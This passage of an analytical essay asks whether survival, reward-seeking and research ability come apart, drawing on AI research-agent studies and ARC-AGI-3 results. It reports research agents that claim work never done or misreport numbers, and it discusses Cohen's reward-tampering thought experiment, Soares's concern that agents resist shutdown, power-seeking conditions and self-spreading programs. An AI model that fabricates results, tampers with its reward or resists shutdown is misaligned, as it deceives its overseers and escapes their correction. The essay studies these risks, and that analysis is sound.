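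Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were marking a machine's work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A larger test, reported in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. About half were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate, so the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question. Nine agents each wrote all 15 papers. They could read the conditions in advance, but none of the 135 papers met them all.

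This test is easier to fail than it sounds, because one missed item is enough. If a paper had to satisfy 30 items and had a 95% chance on each, independently of the others, it would pass only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). At that rate, about 29 of the 135 papers would still have passed, so the agents were making more than occasional mistakes. More worryingly, 114 papers failed on integrity, mostly for claiming work that was never done or giving numbers that their own records contradicted. Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing on integrity, but Astra was also the automated judge.

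Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and found no sign of disguised results. They had told the main agent to double-check its helpers, and it caught five cases in which a helper had made up or misreported a result. The two studies' findings may therefore differ partly because of the instructions and partly because of how strictly each study defined honesty.

Agents that check one another can be quite careful. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories shared a server, reviewed one another's studies and founded a journal. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, without being told which were which. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала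 научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), the agents' papers averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human preprints, but 7.05 for novelty, compared with 7.45. AI judges may be too generous to AI writing, which would inflate the gap in rigour but would not explain the agents' lower scores for novelty.

Language models do far more research than any animal except humans. They propose causes that nobody can see and design experiments to test them, which no crow has been shown to do. They are much weaker at deciding which questions are worth asking and at noticing that an approach has failed.

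### Unfamiliar worlds

A model that can prove a theorem may still be unable to cope in an environment it has never read about. ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize organisation, is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a model that reaches the goal after many unnecessary actions scores badly.

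A language model plays through a harness, the software that shows it each screen and passes its moves to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes, but not why it had made those moves. This is rather like HM, the patient who couldn't commit new events to long-term memory, playing a long game with a notepad. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with a summary, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

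ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with both kinds of harness for the newer model, on games that are not public:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves more of the model's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No figure on these games |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95%, by a software vendor's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

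The vendor is Strands Agents, which ran Opus 5 in its own harness. People have misused these numbers by comparing scores from different columns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol. People attributed the improvement to the new model, but it came partly from the harness. In the first column, where the conditions are the same, the best score still rose from almost zero to 62.7% within 2026.

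Which column is fairer depends on the purpose. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models, and thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The second column is better for a comparison with animals, because tests of animals don't erase their memory after each move, and the ForageWorld agents are judged by the versions that had memory. For Astra, memory mattered more than thinking time. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the first.

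Astra also wrote a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make in what order. This looks a lot like a world model used for planning. In the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

These games still aren't survival tasks. ARC Prize points out that, unlike the real world, they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Ordinary video games are a little closer to survival tasks. OpenAI lists Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire among the games that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten. In Slay the Spire, the player has one life and carries injuries from each fight into the next, so the game rewards looking after oneself. Sol also completed a randomised challenge in the sequel, which came out after Sol's training data ended. Models only slightly older than Sol did badly at learning from play. Kirgis and colleagues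 cite an Epoch experiment in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could keep notes on a complicated board game but were no better at it after 30 games.

Like the planner in the invented forest, an animal also has to feed its own brain. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one of these games would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the price of using a model covers much more than power. But Astra could win every game and still use more energy than it could gather by foraging.

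### What did reward add?

Language models bear on the reward-is-enough hypothesis only if reward had something to do with their abilities. Most of their knowledge came from text. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that the later stage, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, adds less than people think. They compared models before and after that stage while allowing many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

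$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the easier one 10% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts at each problem | Average solved before | Average solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 200 | 99% | 50% |

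On a single attempt, training seems to have made the model over seven times better. With 200 attempts, the untrained model does much better, because it could already solve both problems occasionally. Yue's team found similar crossovers in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They concluded that the training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and could even narrow the range of problems it could solve.

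Researchers at Nvidia replied the same year with a method called ProRL. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mixture of tasks, and tried to keep it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weakest. This suggests that Yue's result was partly due to short training on familiar kinds of problem, although the same may not be true of larger models.

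It seems reasonable to call an ability new if training raises the chance of finding a proof from one in 10²⁰ to one in two, because nobody would have found the proof by trying the old model repeatedly. Raising the chance from 10% to 90% is better described as improving reliability. Strictly, reinforcement learning only changes the odds in both cases, since a language model gives every possible sequence of words some probability.

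Two later studies support the view that reward can add to what a model can do. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers whose reasoning was also correct, the advantage that untrained models had with many attempts largely disappeared. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly combining two of them. The model could then combine more than two, which it had not practised. Further training on worked examples did not have that effect. This result is more relevant to research than another mathematics score would be, because different animals have different pieces of research ability, and the difficulty may lie in combining them. However, the model had to know the individual operations first, and combining operations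 on letters is very different from running a forester's trial.

Research is hard to score, which would hamper anyone breeding a scientist and affects these models too. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI has improved results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, while comparable progress in biomedicine would have to rely on slow and expensive tests. Similarly, the models are best at proofs and code, and worst at judging whether a study is good enough to publish. Kirgis and colleagues think AI reviewers might eventually supply a reward for that judgment, since theirs were right to reject the agents' drafts. But both drafts were bad, so the reviewers may reject good papers too.

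This is roughly what Silver and colleagues' condition predicts, that training yields the abilities it repeatedly requires. It doesn't support the idea that the requirement has to come from survival. The agents that learned from reward alone in simulated worlds have produced nothing comparable, so much of the ability must come from the text.

### Animals and ghosts

In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, contrasted language models with animals, partly in answer to Sutton's rejection of such models. He argued that animals start with brains that evolution has already set up. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they give a network a good start by training it to imitate an enormous number of human documents. He calls the results "ghosts", imperfect copies of something people left behind, and thinks they are a different kind of mind from an animal's. Further training might make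 them more or less like animals.

He also had an explanation for why language models' abilities are so uneven. An animal has to be adequate at everything its life depends on, because a single fatal weakness can kill it whatever its strengths. A language model that fails at a simple task only loses a few points. If this is right, survival training should produce broad competence with few gaps, while training on text and checkable problems should produce exceptional ability in some areas and gaps in others. An agent that proves an open conjecture but can't manage a week's budget fits the second pattern.

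The contrast is less sharp than the names suggest. Squirrels also have gaps in their abilities, but these don't show because living in the forest doesn't require the abilities they lack.

### Is this a double dissociation?

Nobody will dispute that the language model is better than the squirrel at research. A double dissociation also requires the squirrel to be better at survival, which is mostly an assumption. The model can't bury a nut because it has no body, but a paralysed naturalist can't bury one either, and this is little evidence about whether the model could work out where the nuts are. The model has also never had to survive, which doesn't show that it would be unable to.

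The rapid change in ARC-AGI-3 scores is a reason not to rely heavily on the model's half of the contrast. At the start of 2026, a score below 1% seemed to support the claim that language models can do mathematics but can't learn an unfamiliar world. Part of that weakness came from the harness rather than from an inability to learn, and better models removed much of the rest.

Some evidence suggests that research agents are poor at managing resources, a skill closer to foraging. An agent's budget is its closest equivalent to a food supply, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study managed theirs badly. In one run, the agent handed in a paper that its own reviewer still rejected, with 59% of its model budget unspent. In the later run, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. An animal that managed its winter food this way would usually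 die. But these agents had never practised with budgets of this kind, whereas the ForageWorld networks had billions of steps to learn to balance food against water.

Everything the models learned from text came from people who had eaten, kept warm and raised children, and the Erdős test also supplied 476,000 mathematics papers to consult. Survival therefore did produce the models' research ability, but indirectly. This doesn't show that any agent able to do research must itself be a capable survivor, just as a mathematician who learned from teachers who could walk is still a mathematician if she is bedridden. Language models are not a counterexample to the weaker claim that research ability must originally come from survivors, and it is hard to think of a machine built by humans that would be one.

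Because language models inherit scientific knowledge from people, they are also a poor guide to what an isolated agent could do. People rely on the science of earlier generations too, but they can add to it from their own experience of the world. None of these experiments measured how far a language model could do that without people to ask questions, check its work and supply electricity.

The missing half would not be hard to measure. Experimenters could put a current model into ForageWorld with its memory intact and count how long it lives, then test the trained ForageWorld network on the hidden switches. If the model solved the switches but died early in ForageWorld, and the network could only guess at the switches, each would have outperformed the other on one task. If the model lived as long as the network, the supposed dissociation would hold in only one direction. Experimenters should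 record the date and the harness along with the score.

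## What does this change in arguments about catastrophic risk?

Many people who worry about AI imagine one system that seeks reward, plans far ahead and invents things that people can't. If these traits can occur separately, evidence that a system has one of them isn't enough to show that it has all three. This weakens an argument about catastrophe more if the argument depends on inferring planning and research from reward-seeking than if those abilities are among its premises.

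### An agent that takes control of its reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made one of the most precise arguments of this kind in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen explained the thought experiment behind it in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the number, a program reads it, and an agent receives it as reward. People hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number and so improve the world.

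However, the agent's experience doesn't show whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number in front of the camera, because so far these have always been the same. To find out, the agent could hold up a card with a 1 on it to the camera. If its reward rises, it has found a much easier way to get reward than improving the world. It would then have a reason to prevent anyone from ever taking the card away, and the three researchers argue that it would compete with people for resources to make sure of this. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that using a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with human survival.

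In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that the conclusion follows from six assumptions. Two of them grant the abilities that squirrels may lack:

| Assumption, in plain words | Does it grant planning or research? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | Yes, forming hypotheses |
| It plans under uncertainty, understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding | Yes, planning and deliberate experiments |
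| It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal that people intended | No |
| Finding out which explanation is right costs little, whichever is true | No |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | No |
| An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one if winning is possible | Not by name, but beating people might take both |

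A small calculation shows why planning matters. Suppose that the box shows 0.6, that the agent sees only a 1% chance that the camera's view is what counts, and that trying the card costs it 0.1 of reward in lost time. If the card works, the agent will get 1 instead of 0.6 at each of the next *T* steps. The experiment is worthwhile when

$$0.01 \times (1-0.6) \times T > 0.1, \quad \text{that is, when } T > 25.$$

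An agent that looks more than 25 steps ahead should try the card, while one that cares only about the next step has no reason to. Short-sighted agents are one of the safeguards Cohen discusses.

The argument doesn't claim that reward-seeking produces planning, so squirrels aren't a counterexample. LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen* describes his result as being about algorithms that "explicitly plan over the long term using a learned model of the world." Before applying the argument to an agent that seeks reward and survives well, a developer would need evidence that it also plans and forms hypotheses.

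Part of the argument holds without these assumptions, because an agent with no research ability might still tamper with its reward. If a robot happened to hold the card in front of the camera and its reward rose, ordinary trial and error would make it do so again, without any hypothesis about cameras. Keeping people away from the card for ever is much harder, and trial and error is a poor way to learn it, because people would probably switch the robot off after its first failed attempt. The step from tampering to catastrophe therefore needs the stronger abilities.

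Cohen doesn't seem to think planning is rare. He told the Hear This Idea podcast that a dog learning a trick probably plans, since it has to be in the same room as its owner to get the treat. But the dog could also have come to value the room because treats appear there, as the raven came to value the bottle cap, without planning.

Some critics raise a different objection, that an agent could understand exactly how its reward is produced and still not pursue that reward, just as a monk may know that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse to take it. If they are right, even an agent that can plan and do research might leave the camera alone.

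### Three separate conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about systems that meet three conditions, and he doesn't assume that these dangerous abilities come together. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring great power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings.

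The systems in the earlier experiments meet different parts of this definition:

| Condition | ForageWorld network | Sokoban network | Language models used for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | No | No | In some mathematics |
| Agentic planning | Not shown | Yes, on one small board | Yes, though less reliably on longer tasks |
| Strategic awareness | No sign of it | No sign of it | They have read a great deal about power; whether their plans use it needs its own test |

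Treating the conditions as separate doesn't mean that they are unrelated. The probability that a system meets all three is

$$P(C)\times P(A \mid C)\times P(S \mid C, A)$$

where *C*, *A* and *S* stand for the three conditions in order. Suppose that a future system has a 50% chance of advanced capability. Somebody who thinks that capability nearly always brings the other two will put the total close to 50%. Somebody who gives agentic planning a 60% chance in a capable system, and strategic awareness a 50% chance in a capable planner, will put it at 15%. Carlsmith's framework lets these two people see that they disagree about how the abilities are connected, but it doesn't tell them who is right. It also makes research only one way to be dangerous, since a system could meet the first condition by being extremely persuasive.

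### Do long tasks require wanting something?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that an AI can't become good at long, difficult tasks without also coming to behave as if it wanted things. He defines wanting by behaviour alone. An agent wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

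A long task in the real world, such as a new kind of engineering project, runs into problems that nobody foresaw. To finish reliably, an agent must return to its target after nearly every problem instead of turning to something else. With 20 problems, an agent that returns 90% of the time finishes only 12% of its tasks, while one that returns 99% of the time finishes 82%.

That target may not be the one its developers intended. Soares points out that human desires for good meals and admiring friends once led to many descendants, but then people invented birth control. He fears that an agent good at getting around obstacles in general will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

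Soares claims that anything that succeeds at long tasks will also want things, and animals don't refute this. A squirrel that takes another route when its usual branch is broken wants the nuts in Soares's sense, although it may be unable to plan for next week. The squirrel would be a counterexample only to the reverse claim, that anything that wants things can succeed at long tasks. A counterexample to Soares's claim would be an animal that reliably completes long tasks in a surprising world without returning to any target.

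Burying nuts in October keeps a squirrel alive in February, though the squirrel may never aim at being fed then. Winter comes every year, so natural selection has had time to build this solution into the animal. Hoarding is therefore not a counterexample to Soares's argument, which concerns obstacles that nobody has met before. It does illustrate his point about targets. If the squirrel wants to bury nuts and selection rewarded it for surviving the winter, its goal differs from what selection rewarded.

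The argument is weaker where it infers that an agent persistent at one task will also resist being shut down. If "wanting" just means reaching a target despite obstacles, then an agent that succeeds at tasks full of obstacles wants things by definition, and Soares admits that this point feels almost tautological. But resistance to shutdown doesn't follow from that definition. A beaver may repair its dam again and again without being stubborn about everything else. The argument therefore needs a separate premise that persistence, rather than knowledge, transfers from one task to others.

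Others have noticed that the persistence needn't belong to the AI. A person can ask a chatbot what to do each time a project runs into trouble, and the project gets finished because the person keeps coming back. In a review published with Soares's essay, the reviewer accepts the link between doing long tasks and wanting things, but describes three ways the danger might be avoided. An AI might also want to act with integrity, and this could outweigh its other goals. Its goals might take a form that doesn't make betrayal attractive in new situations. Or people could decide not to build AIs that do long tasks on their own. The reviewer thought the essay contained no argument against any of these.

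### Understanding without agency

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a system could do research well without being dangerous. Ngo found it plausible that AI systems could understand the world much better than people do and yet be much less *agentic*, by which he roughly meant having large goals and being able to pursue them for a long time. He argued that humans evolved in places where they had to spend all day surviving, and that a system trained to answer questions would need few of the traits this required. He imagined a system that ran excellent experiments for a few days and then forgot what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer.

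Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. It might be possible in principle, but a system that has learned to drive red cars well will, by default, have learned most of what it needs to drive blue ones. He thought hard research and dangerous planning have as much in common, because both involve searching through possible actions for ones that lead to a particular result.

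He made a partial exception for mathematics. A program might prove theorems by combining a huge store of shallow patterns with a fast search, without learning to plan in the real world. Science is different because scientists form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to test them, which requires finding a set-up whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true. The forester's trial is such a set-up, and since its results come only in spring, it also requires long-range planning. A system that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would not have to design experiments, and Yudkowsky agreed that it would be less dangerous.

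It is therefore hard to see how an agent could do all of the forester's work without being able to plan. But planning an experiment could still differ in practice from planning to gain power over people, because the two require different knowledge and goals. Ngo thought that, depending on its training, an agent could have a limited ability to reason about its effects on the world without having a strong one. Yudkowsky was less concerned with how much of this ability an agent had than with which underlying abilities it needed to reason this way at all.

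They also disagreed about which way ignorance misleads people. Yudkowsky said that anyone who doesn't know how people prove theorems will think the skill is more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any thinking creature to both see and hear. The patients HM and KF illustrate Ngo's point, because psychologists had assumed that long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed.

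Ngo's view has since gained some support from language models, which settle open conjectures and run hundreds of experiments but manage their budgets badly. This evidence isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky's warning was mostly about systems well beyond human ability. He had also said that GPT-3 lacked agency because it had memorised shallow patterns, and he did not expect such memorisation to lead to general intelligence without something more.

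Ngo then suggested separating planning from acting. A system might describe the best plan for an imagined situation without trying to make anything happen. Yudkowsky thought this could make the system somewhat safer, but that somebody would only have to enter the real situation instead to get a plan for the real world. How much this separation helps depends on who reads the plan and whether they understand it well enough to reject a bad one.

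### What in a cat catches the mouse?

Ngo also suggested that a cat's visual cortex recognises patterns and doesn't search for ways to achieve anything. Yudkowsky largely agreed, but said it was no coincidence that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. He argued that the whole cat catches mice in many different circumstances, so something in it must be finding the right movements.

In Yudkowsky's account, when a cat misses a mouse, small changes occur all over its brain. Its successes and failures shape the patterns with which it responds to a new mouse. These patterns work together because the same results shaped all of them, though none may involve a search at the moment the cat jumps. Yudkowsky did not think that the cat imagines plans on many subjects and compares them. He added that people also search through imagined plans, which is part of why people, unlike cats, have spaceships.

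This is close to Lind's account of the ravens. It allows an animal to pursue food very effectively without working out consequences many steps ahead, so catching a mouse doesn't prove that the animal plans far ahead. It also means that failing to find a separate planning part in an artificial network wouldn't show that the network isn't pursuing a goal.

Yudkowsky wrote that even chipping handaxes leads to dangerous planning by default, "if you happen to learn how to chip handaxes in a very general way," but he did not claim that every skill does. He allowed that somebody might one day make an AI that designs microscopic machines with specialised abilities, as a beaver builds dams, and knows nothing about people. He didn't expect this to be the easiest kind to build.

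Ngo proposed asking how much extra reward an AI that designs machines would get from learning about people, compared with getting better at its own job. Yudkowsky answered that human brains became able to build nuclear plants without being rewarded for it. Ngo replied that each human generation has to relearn so much that evolution had to favour brains that learn quickly. An AI that keeps what it has learned might be under less pressure to become general. This is a good reason not to assume that training will repeat what happened to humans, although developers may make systems general on purpose.

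### Harm without research

A program that survives well but can't do research could still be dangerous, even if it could never invent a weapon. Viruses and bacteria can't do research either, and they have killed enormous numbers of people. An imported fungus nearly wiped out the American chestnut, and the rabbits that settlers released in Australia in the nineteenth century spread across much of the continent.

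What these have in common is that they multiply faster than anything removes them. Suppose that each copy of a program becomes *r* copies in a week, and that defenders then delete a share *f* of them. The program keeps spreading as long as

$$r(1-f) > 1, \quad \text{that is, as long as } f < 1-\frac{1}{r}.$$

If each copy becomes three every week, the defenders have to delete more than two-thirds of all copies weekly to make the number of copies fall, or more than 90% if each becomes ten. The calculation does not include intelligence, although a clever program might raise *r* or be harder to find.

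An invader can also use things it didn't invent. Rats reached many islands on ships that people had built. Similarly, a program that can't do research could break into computers with tools that hackers have already written, or get money by repeating a fraud that works.

Research ability still affects how bad the harm could get. When people develop a vaccine, a virus can escape it only through mutations, nearly all of which fail. A program that relied on chance variation would have the same difficulty once defenders found a method that worked. One that could study the defence might find a way round it before losing most of its copies. A program's lack of research ability is therefore a reason to think people could eventually contain it, but is little guide to how much damage it would do first.

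### What evaluators may infer

People who evaluate new AI systems would like short tests that predict performance on longer ones. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, which its researchers suspected come before reliable work on long tasks. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8.

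These preliminary results suggest short tests can be useful, but the correlation may not hold for other kinds of system, as with the jays' test scores. Fixing a known fault is also different from deciding what to investigate, so even a good prediction of SWE-Bench scores wouldn't be a prediction of research ability.

A survival test might reveal little about whether a system can do research, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20% of new systems can do research, and that 60% of them pass a survival test, compared with 40% of the other systems. Evaluators also have a direct test of research ability, which 90% of the capable systems and 10% of the others pass.

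| Test | Chance that a system can do research if it passes | Chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 27% | 14% |
| Research | 69% | 3% |

With these figures, the survival test is somewhat informative, because passing it raises the chance that a system can do research from 20% to 27%. But most systems that pass still can't do research, and one in seven of those that fail can. The true figures are unknown, and finding them would require testing many systems for both abilities. Until somebody does, evaluators shouldn't treat success at survival-like tasks as showing that a system can do research, or failure as ruling it out.

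Evaluators should also test planning separately, with goals and delays that the system hasn't practised. They should do the same for the ability to spread or do damage using existing tools, since a system could fail every research test and still be good at that. When a system fails any of these tests, evaluators should try it with its memory intact and with the question asked in other ways before concluding that it lacks the ability.

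Evaluators should also test systems in the combinations that people will use. For example, a model may design good experiments but lose track of its work after a few days. A simple program that never loses track may be unable to design experiments, but it could restart the model, remind it of its goal and carry out its instructions. Each might look safe when tested separately, yet together they could do long research projects that neither could do alone.
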